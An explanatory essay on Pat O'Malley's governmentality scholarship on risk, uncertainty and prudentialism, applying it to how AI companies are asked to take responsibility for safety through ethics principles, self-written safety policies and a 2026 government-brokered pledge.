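# O'Malley on uncertainty, prudentialism and the responsibilization of AI developers

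## Background: governing conduct, and the documents in dispute

Governmentality is the French philosopher Michel Foucault's term for the ways of thinking and practical methods that states and others use to steer people's conduct. Pat O'Malley, a sociologist of law and crime, has used the idea since the early 1990s to study how people come to deal with hazards: who has to foresee them, who pays for the damage, and how much the state still does. Most of that work is about insurance, crime, drugs and contract law. It bears on artificial intelligence because the companies building the most capable AI systems have promised to do much of the work to make them safe. They help to draft ethical principles, write their own safety policies and sign pledges at the invitation of governments. One can read this as a state handing a public duty to private firms. Whether that reading is right depends on the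 documents, the companies' record and what it means to govern someone.

### Government as the steering of conduct

In lectures in Paris in 1978 and 1979, Foucault used "government" to mean an activity rather than, as in everyday English, a body of ministers and officials. He defined this activity as "the conduct of conduct". Colin Gordon, in the opening chapter of Burchell, Gordon and Miller's *The Foucault Effect* (1991), explains this as any activity that aims to shape, guide or affect how some person behaves. A ministry taxing cigarettes, a school setting a timetable and a person dieting are all governing in this sense, though the dieter governs only themselves. Foucault was interested in how these forms of government connect, but the lectures dealt mainly with politics.

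He also held that power can be exercised only over people who are free to choose how they act. A guard who drags a prisoner out of a cell is using force, but one who offers an earlier release for good behaviour is using power in Foucault's sense, because he is influencing a choice the prisoner still makes. Because the governed keep this freedom, they can also make demands of their own. Gordon describes how governments that took an interest in the health and sexual conduct of individuals soon met individuals who based political demands on those same concerns. Similarly, if a government tells an AI company that safety is the company's own responsibility, the company may conclude that it also gets to decide what counts as safe.

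Nikolas Rose and Peter Miller, two social scientists in London, turned Foucault's rather sketchy remarks into a method that others could use. Their *Political Power beyond the State* (1992) separates the programmes of government from its technologies. A programme is a design for how some part of life ought to run. Programmes appear in white papers and in the proposals of charities, business groups and professional bodies. Every programme needs some account of the thing it is meant to improve. For example, someone has to describe an economy before anyone can set out to manage it. Technologies are the everyday means of carrying out a programme, such as forms, tables, examinations, account books, training courses and the layout of buildings. "Technique" is a less confusing word for them when the thing to be governed is itself a technology. A technique of government is a repeatable method for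 steering conduct, such as an insurance table, a legal duty of care or a published safety threshold.

Miller and Rose (2008) write in *Governing the Present* that "to become governmental, thought had to become technical", by which they mean that someone who diagnoses a problem is only a critic unless they also propose a way to act on it.

Rose and Miller's best illustration comes from seventeenth-century France. The programme of Colbert, the minister who ran commerce and finance for Louis XIV, was to know the kingdom and its trade in fine detail. The techniques included an ordinance of 1673 on how private businesses should keep accounts, textbooks that taught merchants to do so, and provincial officials who ran inquiries and sent the results to the centre. Merchants could still buy and sell as they pleased, but they now had to write their business down, and could then compare it with the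 way a business ought to look. Rose and Miller think that making people write things down is already a way of governing them.

This is what they mean by government at a distance, a phrase they borrowed loosely from the sociologist of science Bruno Latour. An authority uses accountants, doctors, managers and other experts to influence people it doesn't command, who may be far away or formally independent of it. It succeeds to the extent that everyone involved comes to describe their own aims in compatible terms. These people remain free, and the authority often offers them more freedom on the understanding that they will use it in a calculating and responsible way.

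Governing conduct often goes wrong. In the 1950s the British Ministry of Health had to steer a new national hospital system with some 380 local management committees, without even basic figures on how many doctors there were and where they worked. It mostly sent hospitals circulars urging them to act, about 120 a year, which they could ignore. Doctors had built what Rose and Miller call an enclosure, an area where their expertise let them make decisions that outsiders could not easily overrule. Spending on studies of hospital efficiency rose from £18,000 to £250,000 within a few years in the 1960s, with little result. The enclosure gave way only from the 1970s, after costs had climbed, rival groups of health workers had begun to contest the doctors' authority, and health economists had given managers a way to judge treatments without relying on doctors' opinions.

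The parallel with AI is fairly close. AI companies know more about their own models than any ministry, and a document that only urges them to be careful could end up like the circulars. But the ministry also paid for the hospitals, which gave it leverage that governments mostly lack over a private AI company.

### Liberal and neoliberal government

In this literature, "liberal" government is rule by authorities who accept that markets, families and firms have workings of their own, which no official knows enough to command, and who try to shape those workings without taking them over. The term does not refer to the left or to any party. Rose and Miller trace this form of government to the later eighteenth century. Philanthropists, doctors, managers and parents did much of the shaping.

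The welfare states of the twentieth century tied many of these scattered efforts to public budgets and offices, mainly through social insurance. Neoliberal government began as an attack on that arrangement. From the mid-1970s, in Britain, the United States and elsewhere, its supporters argued that planners know too little, that bureaucracies fuel their own growth, and that public provision makes people dependent. They wanted markets to replace planning, and they wanted citizens to buy their own security and be enterprising in running their own lives.

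Rose and Miller argue that the state gives up some direct control over firms and public services and acts on them instead through contracts, competition and financial measures. They therefore reject the description of this change as the state shrinking. When British hospitals had to express everything they did in cash, from the operating theatre to the laundry room, they became easier for central government to govern. "Neoliberal" here names a method of governing in which authorities give actors more freedom and then steer them through markets, measurements and their own sense of responsibility.

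O'Malley has asked in his own research whether "neoliberalism" is an adequate idea. In *Neoliberalism and Risk in Criminology*, O'Malley (2008) finds neoliberal policy on prisons and crime so unstable that politicians from neo-conservatives to social democrats can absorb it, with very different results. So when we call an AI policy neoliberal, we describe something about its method but rather little about its effects.

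### O'Malley's interest in how techniques are used

O'Malley taught and did research in New Zealand, England and Australia, held a research chair in criminology in Ottawa from 2002, and moved to the law school at the University of Sydney in 2007. In *Professor Pat O'Malley*, a career sketch on the Australian National University's website, he gives unusual weight to practical work on two drug commissions for the state government of Victoria and on the management of petrol sniffing in remote Aboriginal communities. The work left him with a lasting concern with how people imagine a problem and how that decides what they do about it.

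The same concern runs through O'Malley's main publications. In *Risk, power and crime prevention* (1992), he disputed the view that new techniques of power spread because they are more efficient. He argued that their place depends largely on the fortunes of the political programmes they serve, and cited the rise of neo-conservatism, which had cut back risk-based schemes and expanded punishment. In *Uncertain subjects* (2000), he criticised scholars of governmentality for attending to statistical risk and overlooking uncertainty, which he considers a distinct way of governing through the future. His book *Risk, Uncertainty and Government* (2004) treats risk and uncertainty as complementary techniques rather than natural states of the world. In *Uncertain Governance and Resilient Subjects in the Risk Society* (2013), he extended the argument to the years after the attacks of September 11, 2001,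 when American officials wanted to prepare for disasters that no statistics could predict.

O'Malley's usual opponent is Ulrich Beck, the German sociologist who argued that modern societies have become "risk societies" because they now produce catastrophes beyond calculation. O'Malley distrusts such sweeping theories. In a later handbook chapter, *Governmentality and the analysis of risk*, he asks what is gained by treating genetic risk factors in pregnancy, the profiling of suspected terrorists and the control of speeding drivers as one phenomenon. All three involve risk, but the authorities differ in what they take the problem to be, how they regard the people concerned and what they hope to achieve. He thinks very little follows from the mere fact that a technique uses probabilities.

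The same applies to AI. A company may have an outside auditor test its AI model because it promised to or because a statute requires it. The auditor might run the same tests in both cases, so the tests alone wouldn't show how the audit steers the company, or on whose behalf.

### The documents, and the regulation they are set against

AI ethics principles are general statements of values for AI, such as fairness or human oversight, which carry no legal penalty of their own. A recent example is the Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence of December 4, 2026, which grew out of a meeting that King Charles called in Scotland that September. The ten principles were developed with Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others, according to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). Two of them are that prudence at the frontier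 is common sense and that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) reports that the organizers do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. In the same article, John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, speaking for engineers, says it is "on us" to turn the principles into practice, which means being clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life.

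A frontier safety policy is a more specific document in which an AI company states how it will test its most capable models for severe hazards and what it will do about them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was an early example. It links safeguards to levels of capability, so that more dangerous models are supposed to get stronger protection. Companies write these policies themselves and can revise them.

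On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It is a government-brokered pledge, a voluntary promise that several companies make together at a government's invitation. The companies agreed to monitor their models with internal controls, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the whole process. According to the text quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The commitment creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants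 Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

Public regulation differs from all of these because it consists of binding rules that a public authority makes and backs with inspection, penalties or permission to operate. The signatories of the Joint Commitment made much the same distinction when they wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress did so, a company that skipped its outside audit might face a fine or an order to stop. Under the pledge, it faces embarrassment and perhaps the displeasure of the president who brokered it, which may be significant.

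The theory does not draw this contrast and, if anything, blurs it. Rose and Miller count legislation among the resources of government at a distance. A licensing law, for instance, lets a professional body regulate its own members, and Colbert's ordinance was law too. So a government that steers AI companies at a distance may do so by statute or by invitation. Telling the two apart requires knowing who made the rule and what happens to a company that breaks it.

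Responsibilization means governing by getting others to accept as their own duty a task that public authority performed or could perform. The question is whether principles, company policies and pledges are best read this way, and whether these voluntary policies take the place of public regulation that would otherwise exist or be stricter. The claim that they do, called the substitution claim, is about what would have happened without them, so close reading cannot settle it.

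A description of how power works also cannot show that a policy is bad or that it fails. Miller and Rose deliberately moved from asking why something happened to asking how people governed, and in 1992 they had already declined to look for the real motives or interests behind what people said. In *Governmentality and Risk*, O'Malley (2008) concedes that researchers who take this approach deal overwhelmingly with plans and programmes, and take little interest in how widely people accept them. Such a study could establish that the Joint Commitment makes safety each company's own job, but it would take other evidence to show whether the companies carry out the audits and whether the audits catch anything. Giving companies this job might even be a sensible division of labour, just as Colbert's account books steered merchants but probably also made some of them better at their trade.

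Rose and Miller call government "a congenitally failing operation". They mean that no programme works as its designers imagined, because the people meant to carry it out have purposes of their own. This applies to statutes as well as pledges, so a company's breach of a voluntary promise supports public regulation only to the extent that a law would have worked better.

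## Calculable risk and government through uncertainty

Rules for AI companies, whether the companies or a legislature write them, are mostly about harm that has not happened yet. For the gravest harms, there are no past cases to count. Authorities have often faced this problem, and in work on risk and uncertainty O'Malley studies how they responded and what they made others do. The usual starting point is the distinction between calculable risk and uncertainty, which the American economist Frank Knight drew a century ago.

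### Knight's distinction

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) wanted to explain why profit exists. In the economists' model of perfect competition, prices fall until they only cover costs, yet real firms keep making profits and losses. He thought economists had missed the reason because they used "risk" for both measurable and unmeasurable chances. He kept "risk" for the measurable ones and called the others "uncertainty".

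For Knight, a chance is measurable when someone knows how outcomes are spread over a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past records. People who face such a chance can pool their cases, so that each pays a small fixed charge instead of risking a large loss. Firms treat the charge as one more cost, so nobody earns a profit from it. Uncertainty arises when a situation is so unusual that nobody can group it with similar cases. A manufacturer guessing what customers will want in two years faces this kind of uncertainty, which Knight argued is the source of profit.

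Knight didn't think the line between measurable and unmeasurable chances was sharp. Life insurance came closest to the known odds of dice. Sickness and accident insurance was much further from them, because insurers had no objective way to sort the cases. Underwriters at Lloyd's of London would even insure businesses against the postponement of a coronation, or guarantee the weather in a place with no weather records. This was close to guessing, but Knight observed that cautious, competent guesses could still be profitable, since the errors on unrelated ventures tend to cancel out. He also pointed out that whether a chance is measurable makes no practical difference to someone who faces a single case in isolation. The distinction matters to those who handle many cases at once, such as an insurer, a large company or a government.

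Knight also asked who should predict the future. He wrote that modern society relies on the theory that people predict better when they bear the results themselves, but added that one might doubt it. O'Malley's idea of prudentialism, in which actors manage their own hazards, concerns much the same theory.

### Risk and uncertainty as techniques

Knight held that whether a chance is measurable depends mainly on the situation. O'Malley instead treats risk and uncertainty as techniques that authorities use, so the same event can fall under either. For example, suppose an old oven in a bakery sets the wall alight and the fire burns down the house next door. The neighbour's insurer treats the fire as one of those it expected that year. If someone sues the baker, a court asks whether the baker should have foreseen that the oven would start a fire.

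The insurer deals with calculable risk, a future harm that people manage using statistical probabilities drawn from records of many similar cases. The court takes part in government through uncertainty, which steers conduct by requiring people to foresee and judge possible futures without such probabilities.

In *Uncertain subjects*, O'Malley argues that statistical models take second place where authorities want people to be enterprising. Such models rely on the future repeating the past, while an enterprising person is trying to make something new. O'Malley therefore sees government through uncertainty as more than a fallback for when statistics are unavailable. He also traces its separate history in contract law back to the beginnings of liberalism.

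In *The Uncertain Promise of Risk*, O'Malley (2004) recounts a long disagreement among liberals about statistics. From the late eighteenth century, many promoted insurance as a way to protect the middle classes and teach the poor thrift, and by the end of the nineteenth nearly every household in western Europe had some. Others thought that statistical prediction threatened free will. One outraged commentator complained in 1860 of a "modern superstition of arithmetic". In the 1990s Peter Bernstein, author of a bestselling history of risk, welcomed the economist John Maynard Keynes's remark that about some future events "we simply do not know", because "uncertainty makes us free". People who share this view may prefer that others use their judgement even where a statistical table is available.

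O'Malley doesn't always treat uncertainty as a technique that authorities choose. In *Security after Risk* (2011), he defines it as "those conditions where precise probabilistic forecasting is not possible", which is close to Knight's definition and makes uncertainty a fact about the situation. Officials also can't draw up a table of probabilities for an event with no precedents. O'Malley's claim therefore seems best read in a weaker form, in which the facts limit which techniques are available and authorities choose among those. This version still supports most of the arguments he bases on the claim.

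### The yoke of foresight

O'Malley traces government through uncertainty to the English philosopher and legal reformer Jeremy Bentham. In *Principles of the Civil Code*, Bentham argued that only law could get people to accept "the yoke of foresight", which is painful at first but later becomes "agreeable and mild". He reasoned that people work now for benefits that come later, so few will plant or save if a stronger neighbour can take the harvest. In his view, the state does not need to reward work, as long as it prevents theft. Once people can count on keeping what they make, they start to plan. Bentham called this disposition to look forward "expectation", and thought it linked a person's present to their future and to later generations.

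O'Malley turns this into a liberal duty of foresight, which changes the emphasis, since Bentham's chapter is mostly about what legislators owe to people who plan. *"Uncertainty makes us free"* (O'Malley, 2009) does recognise this side of Bentham. It uses "Benthamite" for the idea that security means giving rational actors a calculable environment, and contrasts this with the "Hobbesian" idea that people transfer their rights to a sovereign. On the Benthamite view, the duty of foresight comes with a public promise of a calculable environment, and it would be rather pointless to demand foresight from people whose surroundings give them no basis for it.

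Judges made reasonable foresight a legal duty, which meant anticipating what a sensible person in the same position would anticipate. The classic contract case is the English decision Hadley v Baxendale (1854). A mill in Gloucester stood idle because a carrier was late delivering its broken crankshaft to the engineers who were to copy it. The millers claimed their lost profits. The court refused because a carrier would not ordinarily expect a mill to depend on one shaft, and the judges assumed that nobody had told this carrier that it did. Since then, anyone who could suffer unusual losses has had a reason to say so before signing, and a carrier who is told can charge more or decline the job.

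Negligence law applies a similar test to people who have no contract with each other. In Blyth v Birmingham Waterworks (1856), a plug on a water main failed in an exceptionally severe frost and flooded a house. The court held that the company was not negligent, because it had provided for the frosts that experience would lead a careful person to expect. The judges relied on general experience of ordinary past winters, without calculating any probabilities.

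The American judge Learned Hand came closer to an insurer's method in Conway v. O'Brien (1940). He broke the question of care into the likelihood of harm, its seriousness, and what a person would have to give up to avoid it. But he thought nobody could put numbers on these factors in practice, and gave this as a reason for leaving the answer to a jury.

*Risk Revolutions in Private Law* raises the question of whether private law helps form a society's approach to risk, security and responsibility or merely contributes to it. Cases like *Hadley* suggest that it can help form one, because the rule gives people reasons to act long before anyone sues. The judgments leave open the empirical question of how many millers and carriers changed their habits.

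O'Malley describes two sorts of person formed by foresight. Bentham's prudent worker is thrifty and diligent and saves in case of hardship. The entrepreneur also looks ahead, but for opportunities. O'Malley notes that in the nineteenth century people saw enterprise as the business of wealthy white men, such as capitalists, explorers and big-game hunters. Nobody wanted the masses to copy them, because a labourer who gambled and lost would become a burden on the community. Neoliberals instead asked everyone to be an entrepreneur, at least of their own life. An AI company has to be both prudent and enterprising, since investors pay it to take chances and the public would like it to be careful.

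### House fires and an unfamiliar factory

An invented example shows how the two techniques differ. An insurer covers 10,000 houses, and its records show that 40 burn in an average year, with an average loss of 50,000 per fire. The expected loss is 40 × 50,000 = 2,000,000 a year. Divided among 10,000 houses, that gives a pure premium of 200, the charge that covers expected losses before expenses or profit. For a single house, the chance of a fire is 40 in 10,000, or 0.004, and 0.004 × 50,000 is again 200.

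The figure is useful because the insurer has so many houses. If fires strike independently, the number of fires will fall between about 28 and 52 in roughly 19 years out of 20. An insurer with only 100 such houses would see no fires in about two years out of three, and would face a bill of 500 for each insured house when one came. Knight warned that fires are not really independent, because they spread. In a town of wooden houses, an average of 40 could mean nine years without a fire and 400 fires in the tenth. The insurer would then owe 20,000,000, having collected 2,000,000 a year.

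So far the insurer has only shared out losses. It starts to influence owners' conduct when it groups the houses by risk and charges each group a different premium. Suppose that 2,000 of the houses have thatched roofs and account for 20 of the fires. The premium for a thatched house rises to 500, and for the others it falls to 125. Owners of thatched houses can now see that a tiled roof might save them 375 a year, although nobody has ordered them to replace the thatch.

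Now suppose that a manufacturer starts drying a new coating with hot air. Nobody has used the process before, so there are no records to look up. The vapour explodes and wrecks the workshop next door. The neighbour sues, and the court asks what a sensible owner would have foreseen. Witnesses might testify that chemists already knew the main ingredient was flammable, that makers of similar coatings ventilate their drying rooms, and that a small trial would have cost little. The court can find the owner careless without anyone estimating how likely the explosion was.

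The duty steers conduct because an owner who expects these questions will probably run the trial and keep notes on it, years before any accident. A premium steers conduct more exactly. The owner of a thatched house knows the price of keeping the thatch, whereas the manufacturer can only guess how much foresight will be enough. The court also decides after the explosion, which by then looks more predictable than it did before. A company releasing a new kind of AI model is in much the same position as the manufacturer.

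### Imagining the disaster

The American commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 concluded that "the most important failure was one of imagination". Yet air defence planners had imagined aircraft being used as weapons. So had Richard Clarke, the national counterterrorism coordinator, who credited his concern more to Tom Clancy's novels than to intelligence reports. The commission wanted agencies to find a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing" imagination. O'Malley finds this a strange request, given that neoliberals had spent decades attacking bureaucracies as rigid. He also suspects that the commission was influenced by hindsight, since it knew which scenario had come true and seems to have ignored the huge number of others that experts had entertained. Officials have since relied on several techniques for dealing with extreme uncertainty, most of which O'Malley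 considers only slightly more sophisticated than Bentham's yoke.

Precaution applies when an activity might do serious and irreversible harm, whether or not anyone has established a cause or even a correlation. In the French philosopher François Ewald's strict reading, officials must then imagine the worst, take far-fetched forecasts seriously, and curtail or stop the activity.

O'Malley doubts that this is what usually happens. Drawing on the legal scholar Elizabeth Fisher, he suggests that precaution may stimulate research into a questionable development and open discussion among scientists, businesses and politicians. In 2000 the European Commission similarly described precaution as a structured way to remedy scientific uncertainty. The sociologists Michel Callon, Pierre Lascoumes and Yannick Barthe go further, arguing that the worst case only marks a limit, so officials must consider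 every hypothesis but need not act on the most frightening one. They dismiss the extreme version of precaution as a journalist's fiction.

O'Malley agrees with Ewald that precaution involves imagining a harm that people will not tolerate. The dispute is over what officials may do next, and O'Malley is not quite consistent about it, because he later says that precaution closes down enterprise and discovery. If Fisher is right, a precautionary official will often commission a study, which is a kind of discovery. Either way, officials still cannot tell which imagined harm to believe, or how to weigh it against what they lose by stopping.

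Officials who turn to preparedness assume they won't prevent the disaster and should get ready for it. They simulate the event using an inventory of what it might hit, information about how vulnerable those things are, and a model of the event itself. In the simplest version, planners lay transparent sheets over a map, for example one showing a flood and another showing the hospitals. Newer versions run computer models built on comparable past events. The planners can then justify emergency plans and the money for them.

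Exercises that act out a disaster can't settle which disaster to choose. Nobody can prepare for every imaginable disaster, yet the commission complained that officials had failed to take an unlikely scenario seriously. Experts can shorten the list of scenarios, but O'Malley thinks they risk the same mistake each time they rule one out.

The Bush administration responded differently in its 2002 National Security Strategy, arguing that the greater the threat, the greater the risk of inaction, even if nobody knew when or where the enemy would attack. O'Malley calls this speculative pre-emption. Governments had made pre-emptive strikes before, but on clear evidence that an attack was coming. Now a suspected enemy and a possible catastrophe were enough, and uncertainty became a reason to act. O'Malley argues that the invasion of Iraq would have gone much the same way whether or not the weapons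 of mass destruction existed. The invaders could later search for weapons, but they could never learn what Iraq would have done if left alone, because the invasion had changed the course of events.

Precaution and pre-emption start from nearly the same problem, a grave but unproven harm. Yet an official who follows Ewald on precaution halts an activity, while the Bush administration used pre-emption to justify invading Iraq. This difference is good evidence for O'Malley's view that uncertainty doesn't determine how people respond to it.

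With resilience, authorities prepare people to cope with disasters instead of trying to picture particular ones. Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defense secretary, urged military staff in 2002 to behave "somewhat less like bureaucrats and more like venture capitalists". The American military later required all 1.1 million troops to train in emotional resilience. A programme at Fort Bragg, an army base, taught soldiers to redefine a crisis as a challenge, and its modules included optimism, social support and coping style. The programme relied on research into the habits of people who cope well. The coping module, for example, drew on a finding that Gulf War veterans with these coping skills had fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

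On this basis authorities can train people and then leave much of the coping to them. O'Malley sees this as a return of Bentham's entrepreneur. Precaution, preparedness and pre-emption offer freedom from some harm, while resilience offers the freedom to thrive on whatever comes. But we cannot tell from a finding about veterans' symptoms whether the training will help in a disaster that nobody has pictured, or who ought to have prevented it. The political theorists Michael Dillon and Julian Reid interpret resilience more darkly, arguing that planners value people for their usefulness in protecting infrastructure. O'Malley thinks this describes only one tendency, and would rather be cautious about resilience than condemn it.

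### Insurance without tables

O'Malley and Roberts (2014), in *Governmental Conditions for the Economization of Uncertainty*, found that Australian fire insurers did not use statistical tables until well into the twentieth century, although insurance ought to be the clearest case of calculable risk. Beck, the theorist of the risk society, had assumed that insurers rely on such tables throughout. The Australian insurers instead had agents inspect each building, add up the hazards they found and use the total as a guide to the premium. The agents also judged the owner's character. One South Australian expert advised in 1889 against insuring any building that gave an experienced surveyor a bad feeling, even if the surveyor could not say why. The method was slow and expensive, but O'Malley reports that fire insurance before actuarial tables was profitable and fairly stable.

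Insurers in other branches had urged the fire offices to become more scientific. Weak building rules in Australian cities prevented this, because two warehouses of the same type might have little in common. In 1902 the insurers' own electrical inspector in Melbourne condemned more than a tenth of the installations the city council had approved. Insurers could treat buildings in the same class as roughly alike and rely on statistics only after the mid-1920s, when governments began to introduce and enforce adequate building rules. O'Malley and Roberts call such regulation necessary for the change but do not claim that it was sufficient. Knight, writing in 1921, likewise found that fire insurers had only recently begun to measure real probabilities, and that much still depended on judgement even after they had defined thousands of classes.

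Knight's test for risk is whether similar cases exist, and Australian governments helped to create those cases for fire insurers. This fits O'Malley's view of risk as a technique better than the idea that hazards are inherently measurable or unmeasurable. It also makes it harder to treat private risk management as an alternative to public regulation, since the insurers needed regulation before they could calculate risk.

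*The Regulatory Paradox of Climate Insurance* (2026) reports that American insurers have responded to rising climate losses by moving from heavily regulated markets to "surplus lines", where customers have fewer protections. Some have reorganised as smaller, thinly capitalised firms that a large catastrophe could bankrupt. Looser pricing rules also let insurers set rates that obscure how exposed a house is. Each insurer may reduce its own exposure this way while the housing market as a whole becomes more vulnerable. This example is more about who bears the losses than whether they can be calculated, but here too the rules shape what private insurers do.

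Terrorism insurance mixes calculable risk and uncertainty in another way. Insurers sell it, although Beck thought terrorism uninsurable. They use expert elicitation, asking experts when and how an attack might come, and base their estimates of the damage on natural disasters, military assessments and reactor failures. O'Malley accepts that the damage estimates are probably reasonable, but regards the elicitation as well-informed guesswork.

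Suppose, again with invented numbers, an attack would destroy a building worth 100 million, and three experts put the yearly chance at 1 in 50, 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000. The same arithmetic as for the houses gives pure premiums of 2 million, 500,000 and 100,000. The chance of ten years without an attack is about 82% if the first expert is right, 95% if the second is and 99% if the third is, so a quiet decade hardly helps the insurer choose between them. A house insurer who expected 40 fires a year when the true average was 80 would discover the mistake within a year. A premium can therefore look like calculable risk even when the insurer's main evidence is somebody's judgement.

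Airport screening can have the opposite combination, with plenty of data but no settled probability. O'Malley uses the geographer Louise Amoore's example of a rule that picks out a passenger who paid cash, chose a certain meal and is flying a certain route. Nobody claims that these facts cause terrorism, and officials may drop the rule after a short time. Officers treat a match only as a reason to look further.

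### Judging one technique at a time

Cases like these help explain why O'Malley later gave the contrast between risk and uncertainty less weight. In his handbook chapter, he still thinks it matters whether authorities rely heavily on statistics, but he suggests that differences among risk regimes may matter far more for how people are governed.

O'Malley had already proposed some questions for comparing techniques in 2004, when he complained that critical criminologists focused too much on the negative side of risk. One question is whether a technique includes or excludes people. In the invented example, a premium of 500 might drive poor owners of thatched houses out of insurance, while a compulsory scheme that charged everyone 200 would keep them in.

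He also asks whether a technique sets groups against each other, so that one can gain only at another's expense. The flat charge does this to some extent, because it costs the owners of tiled houses 75 a year more than they would otherwise pay. O'Malley had harsher cases in mind, such as "actuarial justice", in which authorities lock people up because they belong to a category with a high rate of offending. Offenders are then treated only as threats, and any protection for potential victims comes at the offenders' expense.

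O'Malley's remaining question, whether a technique polarises risk and uncertainty, is less clear. He objects elsewhere to the assumption that people who lack statistics have almost no way to think about the future, so he probably means techniques that leave no room for judgement beside the numbers. An example would be a parole board that must follow a score and may not weigh it against what it knows of the prisoner. The old Australian fire agents did rather well by this test, though they might have done badly on exclusion, since they could turn away an owner whose character they disliked.

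These questions don't lead to a general verdict on risk, and O'Malley doesn't offer one. He ends the 2004 article by suggesting that a democratic politics of security may be more promising than a politics of risk, presumably because people would then argue about whom to protect, and who should bear the burden, before choosing a technique.

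## Prudentialism: making actors manage their own hazards

Under prudentialism, each actor has to foresee, reduce and pay for the hazards it faces instead of relying on collective provision. O'Malley worked out the idea in his 1992 article on crime prevention, which he revised as "Risk and responsibility", a chapter in Barry, Osborne and Rose's *Foucault and Political Reason* (1996). He wanted to explain why governments began to cut back social insurance in the 1980s, after it had spread for much of the twentieth century. Scholars had good explanations for its spread, but the leading theories of insurance made the cuts hard to understand.

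### Why some techniques spread

The theories came mainly from two French thinkers, Ewald and the sociologist Jacques Donzelot. Courts often struggled to establish who was to blame for an accident. Donzelot argued that once people saw misfortune as a result of their dependence on one another, insurance became a more effective and more moral answer than arguing over blame. Insurance also calmed politics by turning disputes about injustice into technical questions about contributions and benefits.

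Mcfall (2007), in *Prudentialism and the 'missionaries' of life assurance*, sets out O'Malley's objection that these writers made history look like evolution, with the fittest technique surviving. He took them to mean that insurance had displaced older techniques of discipline, which work on one person at a time, because it regulated whole populations more efficiently.

O'Malley's own explanation for the move away from social insurance was political; pooling losses had not become any less efficient. The governments that built social insurance wanted a more productive workforce and less damage from unemployment and poverty. Neoliberals wanted to cut those benefits, though they did not object to insurance that people bought for themselves. In O'Malley's words, the new arrangement "throws back upon the individual the responsibility for managing risk".

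British life insurance fits this thesis poorly. Insurers began selling unit-linked policies, whose value rises and falls with an investment fund, so customers took on a market risk that insurers used to carry. The Economic History Society's *Financial neoliberalism* reports that over 12 million of these policies were in force by 1990. It finds that the change had little to do with mainstream politics and that Margaret Thatcher's reforms only sped it up.

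It seems better to limit the thesis. Politics decided how far governments cut public benefits, but private firms could also shift risk to their customers on their own initiative. One could defend the broader thesis by counting an insurer's business plan as a political programme, since Rose and Miller use "programme" that broadly, but then almost nothing could refute it. O'Malley later gave business more weight, placing risk "at the intersection of capital and political governance" in the abstract of a 2002 essay, reproduced in Legal History Blog's *O'Malley on Imagining Insurance* (2010).

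### From thrift to private cover

The older prudentialism belongs to the nineteenth century, when respectable people expected a man to provide for himself and his family. Mcfall traces its idea of prudence to Adam Smith, who thought prudence more cautious than enterprising and saw it as a willingness to give up some ease now for longer-lasting ease later. O'Malley found a similar prudence in Bentham's thrifty worker.

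Life assurance companies promoted prudence as a duty and described their sales work as a mission. One agents' manual quoted an "eminent minister" who said that if he ever left the church he would sell life assurance. Another suggested that a man could find the money for his premium by occasionally mislaying the key to the wine cellar. Persuading people was difficult. J. H. Phillips, who wrote a manual for agents in 1857, doubted that more than 250,000 people had insured their lives, out of a population of about 30 million. He estimated that there were about 40,000 agents, or one for every six customers.

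Companies later had much more success selling to the working class. Welland reports in *Histories of Habit* that by the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, the Prudential Assurance Company held three-quarters of the British market for working-class life insurance. Thirty percent of these policyholders were children under ten, insured for a few pounds each. An agent recorded every weekly payment in a standard receipt book.

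Workers also looked after themselves collectively, so even at the height of Victorian self-help, the prudent individual often shared risks with others. History Workshop's *Risk and Uncertainty* describes friendly societies, clubs whose members insured one another, as among the earliest and most durable organisations of their kind for working people in Britain.

Buyers of life assurance needed public help too, because they could not tell a sound company from an unsound one. In 1853 a parliamentary committee looked for figures that would let the public judge the companies. The companies' actuaries resisted, telling the committee that safety depended on prudence, judgement and discretion, which no set of accounts could show. Two large companies, the Albert and the European, collapsed in 1868 and 1869. An Act of 1870 made new companies deposit £20,000, keep separate accounts for life business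 and have an actuary value their affairs periodically.

Some commentators wanted the state to go further and run life assurance itself, as it ran the Post Office. C. J. Bunyon, the actuary of the Norwich Union, feared that the government might learn how to do so from the figures collected under the Act. The government never took over the companies, and even the National Insurance Act of 1911 left the main ones with their business intact. But the episode supports O'Malley's view of techniques, because the same actuarial methods could have served private companies or a public monopoly, and the choice between them was political.

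Rose points out in *Government and Control* that the planners of social insurance always hoped to preserve prudence, the habit of providing for the future, but they spread the obligation across society and made the state the guarantor. From the 1980s, neoliberals attacked this guarantee as a promise that governments had never kept and could not afford. Private pensions and health insurance replaced it, and people chose these with advice from experts who often had something to sell.

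Cauchie and Chantraine, in *Use of Risk in the Government of Crime*, contrast this new prudentialism with the old. A prudent Victorian was supposed to live up to a moral model set by others. The new prudent person is supposed to work out the costs, benefits and consequences of each choice, in every part of life, and take responsibility for the result. The contrast is a deliberate simplification, and Mcfall's evidence suggests it is too sharp. Victorian companies advertised the certainty of actuarial science alongside the duty to one's family, and they expected customers to calculate. Mcfall thinks O'Malley may have underplayed this history and made the drift away from social insurance look unprecedented. Perhaps the main difference in the 1980s was that there was a welfare state to cut, which the Victorians did not have.

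### Locks, leaflets and the reasoning burglar

O'Malley's main case is situational crime prevention, which means making crimes harder to commit by changing places and objects, without trying to change offenders. British Home Office researchers had worked on it since the early 1970s. Many criminologists disliked it, and critics said it would only move crime elsewhere. So the technique existed for some years before neoliberal governments found a use for it, as O'Malley's thesis would suggest.

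In *Reinventing prevention*, O'Malley and Hutchinson (2007) say that insurers and others with an interest in protecting property had achieved something similar for fire by about 1900. Crime prevention came most of a century later, even though thieves threaten much the same property as fires do. This delay is odd if efficiency decides which techniques spread. O'Malley and Hutchinson credit neoliberal government and the insurance industry together for the eventual arrival of crime prevention.

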